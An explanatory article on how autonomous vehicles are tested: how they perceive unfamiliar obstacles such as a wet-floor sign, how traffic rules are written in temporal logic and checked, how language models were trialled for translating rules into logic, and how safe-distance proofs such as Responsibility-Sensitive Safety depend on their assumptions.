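# How autonomous vehicles are tested against traffic rules and unfamiliar obstacles

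## How an automated vehicle recognises obstacles and decides what to do

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over at once. Robotaxi companies use these systems in city traffic, and freight companies use them in highway trucks. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven that distance. Most driving is routine. Developers and regulators find it harder to check that a vehicle can also handle situations that were rare or absent in its software's training, and that it obeys the law while doing so.

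The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which an automated system has approval to drive. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) reports that the company, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, had to validate its system in dust storms before it could open a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. When dust or fog cuts visibility too far, the truck leaves the highway or pulls onto the shoulder. An ODD can exclude a dust storm in this way but cannot usefully exclude a dropped mattress, because nobody knows in advance where one will lie.

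Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour approaches a yellow folding wet-floor sign in the middle of a city lane. There appears to be no documented case of a robotaxi encountering such a sign. The closest example is Campus Rover, a student robotics project that tried to detect the signs with a method designed for racing-track cones.

### From sensor data to a path

Most robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar emits laser light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cameras capture colour and lettering. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. At this stage, the sign appears in the sensor data as a patch of yellow pixels and a few lidar points.

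Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. It first separates the pixels and points that belong to an object, such as a sign, from those that belong to the road. This step, called detection, produces a box with a position and a size. A classifier labels the box, for example as "car" or "pedestrian". A tracker links the box to the one found in the same place a fraction of a second earlier and estimates speed and heading from the sequence. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, describe the usual end product as a list of objects, which perception passes to the rest of the software.

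The prediction system estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds. The estimate depends on the object's label, because a pedestrian may step sideways at any moment, while a plastic sign will stay put unless the wind moves it. The planning system then chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Aurora uses what it calls a proposer-ranker design, in which the software generates a broad set of possible behaviours and ranks them. For the sign, the candidates might be to stop, edge left within the lane, change lanes or drive over it.

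All this has to happen early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculate stopping distance in metres as

d = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles an hour and a reaction time of one second, the result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). If perception first reports the sign at 40 metres, a car that brakes in its lane stops with room to spare in the dry and hits the sign in the wet. Wet is, after all, what the sign announces.

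### Why a fixed list of classes is not enough

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Engineers settle on a list of classes, people label many instances of each, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. In one common design the network computes a raw score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software assigns probabilities only to the listed classes, and these add up to one whatever is in front of the camera. If "wet-floor sign" is not on the list, all the probability goes to other classes, perhaps "cone" because of the sign's colour or "pedestrian" because of its upright shape. Other designs score each class separately or include a class for "nothing here". In those designs, the sign may also get a low score in every object class, in which case the software discards it.

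Vassilev and colleagues, for example, tested several standard detectors trained on MS COCO, a public image collection whose 80 classes include stop signs but not wet-floor signs. They set every stop-sign probability below 0.20 to zero, so a stop sign in fog that scored 0.19 would be treated as undetected. They chose this threshold for their own scenario and warn against treating it as a general safety benchmark.

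Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real objects that the system finds, but usually lowers precision, the share of its reports that are right. In Aurora's (2021) examples, a system that detects eight of nine pedestrians has a recall of 89 per cent, and one that reports six parked cars where there are five and a dumpster has a precision of 83 per cent. False alarms can also injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports a TechCrunch finding, based on incomplete workplace-injury data, that sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist, was the most common cause of injury among test drivers.

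Adding wet-floor signs to the list would reduce the problem with those signs, but not with other rare events. The essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that each rare event is unlikely, and so probably missing from the training data, but there are so many different ones that their combined risk is too large to ignore. A rare event can also involve something common with an unusual appearance or setting. Data gathered in fair weather may contain plenty of pedestrians but none in yellow raincoats. Similarly, photographs of wet-floor signs are common, but nearly all are taken indoors.

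Vassilev and colleagues regard training on ever more data as the only known remedy, but doubt that it can ever be complete. Aurora instead uses two perception layers. The main layer handles known classes of object, and a second, the "Remainder Explainer", examines the sensor returns that the first leaves unexplained and determines whether they come from a physical obstacle. Aurora reports that near El Paso this second layer detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, an object absent from its training data, and that the truck steered around it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A system needs examples of a class to name an object, but it can detect that something solid is there without them, because a laser pulse comes back from a plastic sign much as it does from a car door. However, the trailer is a single success reported by the company that sells the system,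 and it does not show how often the system misses obstacles.

Lidar scans in lines, and small obstacles can fall between them, according to Motional, another developer. If neighbouring lines were 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them would be 21 centimetres at a distance of 60 metres and 70 centimetres at 200 metres. Two or three lines would hit a sign 60 centimetres high at 60 metres, but at 200 metres they might all miss it.

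Even when an automated truck is certain it has detected an object, it must decide whether to avoid it, since swerving for a plastic bag creates a danger. Aurora's second layer computes an "avoidance score" from the object's dimensions, probable material and motion, so that the truck may run over a tumbleweed but must avoid a cinder block. The system no longer depends on labelling the object correctly, but it does depend on a machine-learned estimate of what is harmful to hit, including objects such as a hollow plastic sign, which falls somewhere between a tumbleweed and a cinder block.

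### Four failures

The encounter with the sign can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different tests.

A missed object never reaches the object list. If the sign's scores all fall below the threshold and too few lidar points land on it, the planner treats the lane as empty. The same failure occurs on an exit ramp closed with cones when perception does not detect the cones in the dark.

In a misinterpretation, the software puts the object on the list but gives it the wrong meaning. If it labels the sign "pedestrian", the car may wait for the sign to cross the road; if it rates the sign as harmless litter, the car drives over it. At the ramp, perception may locate every cone to within centimetres and still not recognise the row as a closure.

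A wrong response occurs when the software describes the scene correctly but chooses a bad action. For example, it may correctly identify the sign as a solid, stationary object but brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits the car. Or it may correctly register that the ramp is closed but stop the car in a fast lane when it could have continued to the next exit.

A rule conflict arises when two valid rules require different actions and the system follows the wrong one. For example, the vehicle may have to cross a solid centre line to pass the sign. A system that never crosses the line will wait until someone removes the sign, while one that puts progress first may pull out into oncoming traffic. At the ramp, a police officer may be waving cars past the cones, in which case the vehicle should follow the officer's signal. This failure could be classed as a wrong response, but fixing it requires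 changing the priority of the rules, not improving the braking.

Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainties of perception into existence, classification and state, where "state" covers quantities such as position and speed. Existence errors produce missed objects or ghosts, which are reports of objects that are not there. Classification and state errors produce misinterpretations. Testing perception alone cannot reveal a wrong response or a rule conflict, because both arise later in the chain, so Aurora tests perception by itself and then again with the planner connected. A slight shift in the estimated position of a distant object can change the side on which the truck passes it, even though the shift would hardly count as an error in a test of perception alone.

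Failures in sensing and in planning can look the same to an observer. Ubergizmo (2021) described a Waymo taxi due to turn onto a multi-lane street where cones closed the rightmost lane. The car stopped, tried again after the call for roadside assistance, then stopped again and blocked traffic. Ubergizmo wrote that the cones "confused the car's sensors", but a passenger's video cannot establish that, because the sensors may have located every cone accurately while the planner found no path that it rated acceptable.

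### Why a closed road is harder than an obstacle

A car that steers around every solid object will avoid a wet-floor sign, but it can also drive up a ramp closed with cones. If the gaps between the cones are wide enough for a car, lidar detects a few small obstacles with open tarmac between them. The lane is physically clear, and recognising that it is closed depends on the arrangement of the cones and knowledge of what road crews use such rows for. Scoring each object separately for avoidance is little help, because a path through a gap avoids them all.

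The stored map may also support the wrong decision. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, which the software uses as one more input alongside the sensors. The company argues that this frees computing power for anything new, such as a sudden detour. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that a stored map may not update at once. If a crew closes a ramp and the map has not yet updated, the map shows an open ramp, the lidar shows open tarmac, and the only reason not to enter is what the cones mean.

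Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar situation, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes past it are clear. Here Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo admits that these models are too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial detail, so they provide signals to a faster system that does the driving. The example illustrates the purpose of the design but doesn't show how reliably those signals arrive, and a row of cones is much less striking than a fire. The difficulty also occurs in service. Engadget's list of robotaxi troubles includes a Waymo recall over cars that drove into closed roads and construction zones.

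### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain from detection to planning describes a modular system, in which separate components pass results through defined interfaces. An end-to-end system instead uses a single learned network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes the trade-off for General Motors. Modular systems need less data, and engineers can inspect and test each part, but they adapt poorly to new places and rare cases. End-to-end systems improve with large volumes of unlabelled driving data and do not have to reduce the scene to a list of objects, so a sign that fits no class can still affect the steering. However, their internal workings are opaque and hard to validate. In Agarwal's view, placing rules around an end-to-end network makes it safer but no easier to inspect.

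Agarwal argues for GM's own approach, which trains the whole network together but also has it output readable tracks and maps, and limits the final trajectory. Several other developers describe similar designs. Waymo trains its model as a whole and also has it output explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but that layer is also based on AI, so being separate does not guarantee that it will recognise a closure. Torc, a trucking company, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules jointly and adds fixed, rule-based guardrails. Aurora treats the clear provisions of the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver must obey.

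Tesla is the main company to depart from the modular approach. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, contrasted its single network with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors. A summary published with his keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) adds that the system uses only cameras, without lidar, radar or detailed maps. The British company Wayve also uses end-to-end networks, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Aurora predicted in 2024 that no system sold as "end-to-end" would remain purely end-to-end in practice. Outsiders can hardly check this, because nearly all public information about these designs comes from the companies that sell them.

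The software's design determines how much of a failure a tester can see. If the software keeps a list of detected objects, an engineer can check whether the wet-floor sign was on it and how it was labelled. With a pure end-to-end system, the engineer may have only a record of the car's behaviour, which can look the same whether the car missed the object or detected it and responded wrongly.

### Verification, validation and assurance

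Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the vehicle must or must not do. For example, a specification might require the vehicle to keep half a metre from any stationary object taller than 20 centimetres, which a tester could check with a tape measure and a wet-floor sign. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification also does what people need on real roads. A car that drove up a closed ramp between two widely spaced cones could obey the half-metre rule and so pass verification, but it should fail validation. Assurance is the broader task of assembling enough evidence and argument to justify confidence in the system's safety.

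Perception is especially hard to verify. Hoss and colleagues report the view that nobody can fully specify it, except by defining a training set, and that perception testing therefore stays incomplete. No one can write down how every object looks in every light. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software defect, and a classifier that was never trained on wet-floor signs has no fault in that sense. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe its procedure in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Developers first set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as a risk no greater than with a competent human driver, and then break it down into measurable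 targets for classes of scenario in simulation, on tracks and on roads. A developer can write such a target for wet-floor signs, but a target for objects that nobody has thought of has to be based on properties such as the object's size or how much of the lane it blocks.

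## Traffic rules written as formal logic

Few traffic rules are exact enough to check with a simple measurement. The German road traffic code requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front and allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, attribute this vagueness to the needs of the courts, which must be able to decide cases without exact evidence of what happened. Automated vehicles continuously record their speeds and positions, so a computer can check their driving against much more exact rules once someone has written them.

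In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues divide the work of writing a traffic rule in logic into two tasks. Codification translates the rule's sentence structure into logic and leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation defines each term through quantities that a vehicle can record, and they consider this the harder task. For a closed lane, the codified rule is "if the lane is closed, the vehicle is not in it". Concretising the rule requires deciding how many cones close a lane, how far apart they may stand, and whether a car with one wheel over the line is in the lane.

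### Always, eventually and until

Formal logic starts from short statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the lane is closed", and joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Temporal logic adds operators for time. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment from now on, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "A until B" requires B to become true at some point and A to hold at every moment before that. Researchers usually write these operators as G, F and U.

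Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires a driver at a stop sign to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Expressing this in formal logic requires an "until" operator. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) presents a version in which the car stops until there is a safe gap, and the gap must then last until the car enters the junction. Without the second "until", the formula would allow a car to wait for a gap, let it close and pull out anyway.

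This version uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a drive as a sequence of steps and expresses only their order. An LTL rule can require a car to signal before it changes lane, but can't directly require it to signal for three seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so that "eventually" can become "within five seconds". Maierhofer and colleagues also use operators that refer to the past, such as "once", which is true if something happened at any point within a stated past interval.

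Both logics require other software to reduce each measurement to true or false first. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measurements in the formula. An STL specification can contain the comparison "distance to the sign > 0.5 metres", so it can also show how close the car came to breaking the specification.

### The robustness value

The robustness value is a number that shows by how much a recorded drive satisfies or violates a specification. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the usual reading, in which a positive value means that the drive satisfies the specification. For a single comparison, the value is the measurement minus the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Over time, the standard definitions are

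robustness of "always A" = the minimum, over all moments, of the value of A

robustness of "eventually A" = the maximum, over all moments, of the value of A

Suppose a car creeps past the wet-floor sign, and the specification is "always, the distance to the sign is more than 0.5 metres".

| Time | Distance to the sign | Margin (distance minus 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 s | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |
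| 2 s | 0.7 m | 0.2 m |
| 3 s | 0.9 m | 0.4 m |

The smallest margin is 0.2 metres, so the drive satisfies the specification with a robustness of 0.2. If the car had passed at 0.3 metres instead of 0.7, the robustness would be −0.2. Replacing "always" with "eventually" would give 1.5 in both cases, because "eventually" uses the largest margin, from when the car was two metres away. This makes "eventually" useless for a rule about keeping clear of obstacles.

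A number is more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict for comparing drives, and search programs use it to steer simulations towards a violation. But the minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a car that comes 20 centimetres too close for an instant gets the same value as one that stays that close for a minute. If a specification covers both distance and speed, taking the minimum means comparing metres with metres per second, so engineers have to scale the two for the result to be meaningful.

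### A closed lane, step by step

The rule "always, if a lane is closed, the vehicle is not in it" becomes

always (closed → not inside)

where the arrow stands for "if … then". An if-then statement is false only when its first half, the premise, is true and its second half, the conclusion, is false. The vehicle therefore breaks this rule at any moment when the lane is closed and the vehicle is inside it. While the lane is open, the vehicle satisfies the rule wherever it is.

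A program can check such a formula by converting it into an automaton, a small machine that moves between states as it reads the recording. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) does this with the software library Spot. The automaton for the closed-lane rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". At each time step, the program supplies the truth values of "closed" and "inside". If both are true, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

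Now suppose a police officer waves traffic through the closure. Esterle and colleagues add exceptions by negating them and placing them in the premise:

always (closed and not wave → not inside)

This version fails almost at once, because the officer waves for two seconds and the car spends much longer in the closed lane. The formula also has to count earlier waves, so in MTL "wave" can become "once within the last 60 seconds, wave". At 15 miles an hour, a car covers about 400 metres in a minute, so it would still break the rule if it followed the officer's instruction through a longer closure.

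Reopening needs no exception if the software can tell at every moment whether the lane is closed. Often it cannot. The car may pass a row of cones at the start of a closure and then find nothing but empty tarmac until the end. The formula then has to work from two events, "shut" for the start of the closure and "reopen" for its end:

always (shut → (not inside until reopen))

The definition of "until" requires the second event to happen, so a car that stayed out still breaks the rule if the recording stops while the ramp is closed. The usual fix is to add "or always not inside" to the rule.

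There remains the car that is already in the lane when the crew closes it. Maierhofer and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their rule on safe distance: when another vehicle cuts in, the car behind gets a fixed time to restore the gap. Ten seconds to leave a closed lane would work in the same way. With all the exceptions included, the rule reads

always (shut → ((allowed until reopen) or always allowed))

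where "allowed" means

not inside, or once within 60 s (wave), or once within 10 s (shut)

The formula now contains four basic statements and two time limits, neither of which comes from a traffic code. The ten seconds allowed for a car caught in the lane also permit a car outside the lane to drive in, so the formula needs another condition. It also does not yet account for ambulances or road crews.

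### Traffic codes that researchers have formalised

One early motive for this work was liability. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, formalised part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes. They argued that a vehicle that provably always obeys the rules cannot be responsible for a collision.

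Rizaldi and colleagues then used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to formalise the German paragraph on overtaking. They divided the manoeuvre at four moments: when the car first touches the lane divider, when it is fully in the next lane, when it touches the divider again and when it is fully back. They wrote the paragraph as three LTL formulas. Under these formulas, a car that begins to overtake must keep a safe distance from traffic behind it in the fast lane. It must return to its original lane exactly when there is enough room. While returning, it must keep a safe distance from the vehicle it has passed.

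They also proved that parts of the checking program are correct. For example, if the program finds that a point lies within a lane, the point is between the lane's mathematical boundaries. Such proofs rule out programming errors in those parts of the checker, but they cannot show that the definitions match the law.

Esterle and colleagues interpret the same paragraph differently. Rizaldi and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as overtaking only if the car returned to its lane, but Esterle and colleagues cite court rulings that passing is enough. They also relaxed the duty to return "as soon as possible", so that a car must not return before it is safe but may stay out longer. A car that stays in the fast lane for another kilometre would break the Rizaldi formula but satisfy the Esterle one.

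Esterle and colleagues formalised traffic rules for dual carriageways. One rule bans passing on the right, except in diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas. On motorways, the ban still applies in built-up areas. The law gives no figure for dense traffic, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. For "substantially higher speed", they used 10 kilometres an hour, a figure from a court ruling about trucks.

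The researchers then replayed recorded traffic from a merging road in Germany and a highway merge in China and checked every vehicle against the rules. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time in the German recording and 4 per cent in the Chinese one. About 1 per cent of the German vehicles and over 2 per cent of the Chinese ones broke the rule that vehicles must take turns where a lane ends.

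The Chinese figures count violations of German law, so they cannot show that the drivers broke Chinese law. Violation rates also depend on the thresholds used. Esterle and colleagues found far more safe-distance violations than an earlier study, and they attribute the difference to the one-second reaction time they added. They also treat a violation rate near 100 per cent as a sign of a faulty formula, and the replay did expose errors in their definitions. A developer who claims that a vehicle obeys the rules more often than people do would need to publish the thresholds along with the rates.

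Maierhofer and colleagues drew on the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers to write MTL rules for interstates, their term for German motorways. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language before writing it in logic, so that lawyers could check it. They evaluated the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

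One of the interstate rules shows how easily a formula can omit an exception. It forbids a vehicle from standing still on the carriageway, the shoulder or a ramp unless it is in congestion or the vehicle directly ahead is also standing still. A truck that pulled onto a German hard shoulder because of thick fog, as Aurora's trucks do in Texas dust, would violate the formula even though stopping was the safe choice. Esterle and colleagues avoid some such problems by leaving out breakdowns, limited visibility, road signs and lane markings, but this also excludes most of what closes a lane.

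### Rules about space at junctions

LTL treats "there is a safe gap" as a single true-or-false statement and doesn't break it down further. Schwammberger and Alves define it using a spatial logic, with formulas that describe the road in front of the car as a series of segments joined end to end. A car may enter a junction if the road contains, in this order, the space the car occupies before the junction, some free road, and a free stretch inside the junction at least as long as the car.

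The definition is exact but incomplete, since a gap as long as the car would be far too small with a lorry approaching at speed. In a follow-up paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) note that the right size also depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes, but they do not specify it. The spatial logic also represents signs and pedestrians as points without width, on the assumption that signs stand beside the road. It was not designed to handle a wet-floor sign in the middle of a lane.

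Junction rules contain vague instructions as well as vague quantities. Rule 170 of the Highway Code tells drivers to "watch out for road users", without specifying where, when or how. Schwammberger and Alves interpret this as a continual check for other road users whose paths might cross the car's. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) instead selects the clauses that a tester can check objectively. From rule 170, it keeps the requirements to give way to pedestrians and wait for a gap, but drops the instruction to watch out. This approach builds on work by Harper (2021), who turned the Highway Code into assertions, which are yes-or-no questions about a recorded simulation. One assertion for a left turn is whether the car was already indicating when it passed a given point.

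Leaving out "watch out" makes testing simpler, but a car that never looked for pedestrians would pass every remaining assertion if it happened to meet none.

### Conflicting rules and rulebooks

Sometimes no path satisfies every rule, and the conflict may lie in the law itself. Under the German code, traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, vehicles must take turns merging. Esterle and colleagues point out that the code does not make taking turns an exception to the right of way, and that courts often divide the blame when such a merge ends in a collision. Alves and Schwammberger give another example, a red light combined with a green arrow that permits a turn. They propose finding such contradictions before a car encounters them by running formalised rules together in a model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination of states.

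Some conflicts between rules appear only when the vehicle is driving. Schwammberger and colleagues warn that a design that satisfies each rule when engineers check them one at a time may still fail when several apply at once. They suggest using simulation to look for such combinations.

A rulebook handles conflicts between rules by ranking them, so that the higher-ranked rule takes priority. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), describes this idea and a version by Xiao and colleagues in which rules of equal importance share a rank and any two rules can be compared.

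When the wet-floor sign blocks the car's lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line, the car can drive over the sign, wait behind it or cross the line. Suppose the planner ranks three rules from highest to lowest: avoid collisions, stay off the solid line, make progress. It checks the options against each rule in that order. Driving over the sign is a collision, so the first rule eliminates that option. Crossing the line breaks the second rule, so the car waits for as long as the sign is there. If progress ranks above staying off the line, the car crosses when the other lane is clear. If a vehicle is approaching in that lane, crossing risks a collision, so the car waits under either ranking.

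The second ranking fails when the car comes up behind a queue at a red light. Progress still ranks above the solid line, so the car pulls out and drives past the queue. Alves and Schwammberger conclude that the order of priority must depend on the situation. An engineer could keep a fixed order by applying the progress rule only when the lane is blocked by something that will not move by itself. The car would then wait in the queue, but it would have to judge whether an obstacle will move, so which rule it follows would depend on the quality of its perception.

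### Automatic translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand requires knowledge of both law and logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) tested whether large language models could draft them. Its dataset paired each of 50 traffic rules, mainly from the German code and the Vienna Convention, with a correct MTL formula. The prompt contained two worked examples, a list of permitted operators and, in one condition, the reasoning that led to each example formula.

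GPT-4 translated 72.91 per cent of the rules correctly with the reasoning included and 43.75 per cent without it. These percentages match 35 and 21 correct formulas out of 48, presumably the 50 rules minus the two used as examples. GPT-3.5 reached 66.66 per cent with the reasoning, and the best of three openly available models reached 50 per cent.

GPT-4's formulas were all grammatical, so a syntax check would have caught none of the errors. Most errors were wrong connectives, such as "and" in place of "or". A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs "or" in logic, since no car is at both at once. The closed-lane rule bars a car from a lane if the lane is closed and no officer has waved the car in. Changing that "and" to "or" would bar the car even from open lanes unless an officer had waved it in.

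Even people who write the formulas can make mistakes. In one of the two examples in the prompt, a driver should signal for t seconds before overtaking, but under the paper's definitions, a single flash at any point in those t seconds would satisfy the accompanying formula.

The task was also easier than translating raw law, because the researchers had already replaced phrases such as "in control" of the vehicle with measurable conditions. The models mainly had to write the rules in formal logic. Manas and colleagues therefore present TR2MTL as an assistant whose output a person corrects.

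The GPT models they tested date from 2023. Current models would probably score higher, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on the same rules. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes a different use, which it calls experimental. Software retrieves the relevant traffic laws during a drive, and a language model advises the planner, for instance to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This approach doesn't need a stored formula, so lawyers have no formula to review beforehand.

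### A formula sees only what perception reports

Even if every formula is right, a car that checks itself can miss its own violations, because the values of "closed" and "inside" come from its own perception. Suppose the car fails to detect the cones across an exit ramp in the dark and drives up it. "Closed" and "inside" are both actually true, so the car is breaking the rule, but its data records "closed" as false. That makes the premise false and the if-then statement true, so the monitor reports compliance.

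The robustness value can be just as misleading. If perception misses the wet-floor sign and the nearest object it detects is a parked car three metres away, the robustness value for the half-metre rule is 2.5 metres, even as the autonomous vehicle runs over the sign.

The formalisations generally state openly that they depend on the car's information about its surroundings. Manas and colleagues assume in TR2MTL that the sensors detect objects correctly. Maierhofer and colleagues apply several of their interstate rules only to vehicles within sensor range, and limit the car's speed to account for those beyond it. The recorder that Rizaldi and colleagues envisage stores other road users as the car observed them or as they reported themselves by radio. Alves and Schwammberger mention signs made unreadable by dirt or graffiti, and ask for a fallback plan so that the car does not stop forever.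 Such a plan works only if the car notices that it cannot read the sign.

A check need not rely on the car's own labels, because people can go through the recording after a drive, mark the ramp as closed and run the same formula on the corrected labels. The replay by Esterle and colleagues comes close to this, since it used recorded tracks of all the vehicles in a scene. Running the formula on both the original and the corrected labels also helps to locate the failure.

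| Result on the car's own data | Result on corrected labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Violated | Perception missed or misread the closure |
| Violated | Violated | Perception found the closure and the planner entered anyway, or the formula lacks an exception |
| Violated | Satisfied | Perception reported a closure that did not exist, and the planner ignored it |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | The car obeyed the rule as written |

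A pure end-to-end system may not produce a list of objects or closures. Only the corrected labels are then available, with no list to compare them against.

Correction comes too late to stop the car. It also requires reviewers to decide what counts as a closure, which brings back the problem of concretisation. If the cameras recorded only darkness, the reviewers need another source, such as the road authority's log. They also cannot relabel every mile. A drive on which perception missed a closure shows no violation in the car's own records, so developers need some other reason to examine it, such as a complaint, a collision or its selection in a random sample.

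## Mathematical proofs of safe driving and their assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover every drive that meets its premises, including future drives, whereas checking a recording against a formula shows only whether one drive obeyed a rule. Researchers have proved that a car will stop before a stationary obstacle, that it will not run into the car in front, and that it will stay in its lane if its position estimates are accurate enough. The premises concern brakes, other drivers and perception, and a proof applies to a real road only where they hold.

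The main argument for proofs is that test driving cannot supply enough evidence. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, set a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They calculate that demonstrating this rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and say that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again.

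### Stopping before a stationary obstacle

The simplest proof concerns a car approaching something that does not move. During the response time t, before the brakes act, the car travels at speed v and covers v × t. It then slows at a constant rate b, which takes v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

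At 29 metres per second (65 miles an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 14.5 metres before the brakes act and 70 metres while braking, about 85 metres in total. The stopping-distance formula from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is the same, except that it uses friction times gravity in place of the braking deceleration b.

The car stops in time if it detects every obstacle in its lane from at least 85 metres away and responds and brakes as assumed. But on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the braking deceleration b falls to about 2.5 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to about 186 metres. At that distance, a wet-floor sign could fall between two lidar scan lines and go undetected.

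The equation also gives the highest safe speed for a known detection range. If the perception system reliably detects the sign only within 40 metres, the car has to stay below about 43 miles an hour on a dry road.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car following another car needs less room, because the one in front also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate how much in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

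d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate b_max. The rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time, then brakes at only b_min, the minimum rate the model requires. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

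If both cars travel at 29 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 37 metres. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate while responding, the formula reduces to the rear car's stopping distance, which is again 85 metres.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake by at least b_min after its response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-distance formula guarantees no collision during that period. If the rear car has stopped, it may not set off until the distance is safe, so each new stretch of driving also starts at a safe distance.

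The result depends on how other people drive. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 48 metres and has only 37. A higher b_max would cover that case but require longer gaps. If the model set no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat it as stationary and stay about 90 metres back, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

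A second formula covers cars approaching each other. It assumes that both brake, and that the one on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. An automated car that crosses the centre line to pass a wet-floor sign would therefore be the one assumed to brake harder. The full model also has rules on cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and it requires the car to avoid any accident it can without causing another. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration.

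RSS guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, and that no accidents will happen if everybody follows the model. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only sure way to avoid such situations is not to drive.

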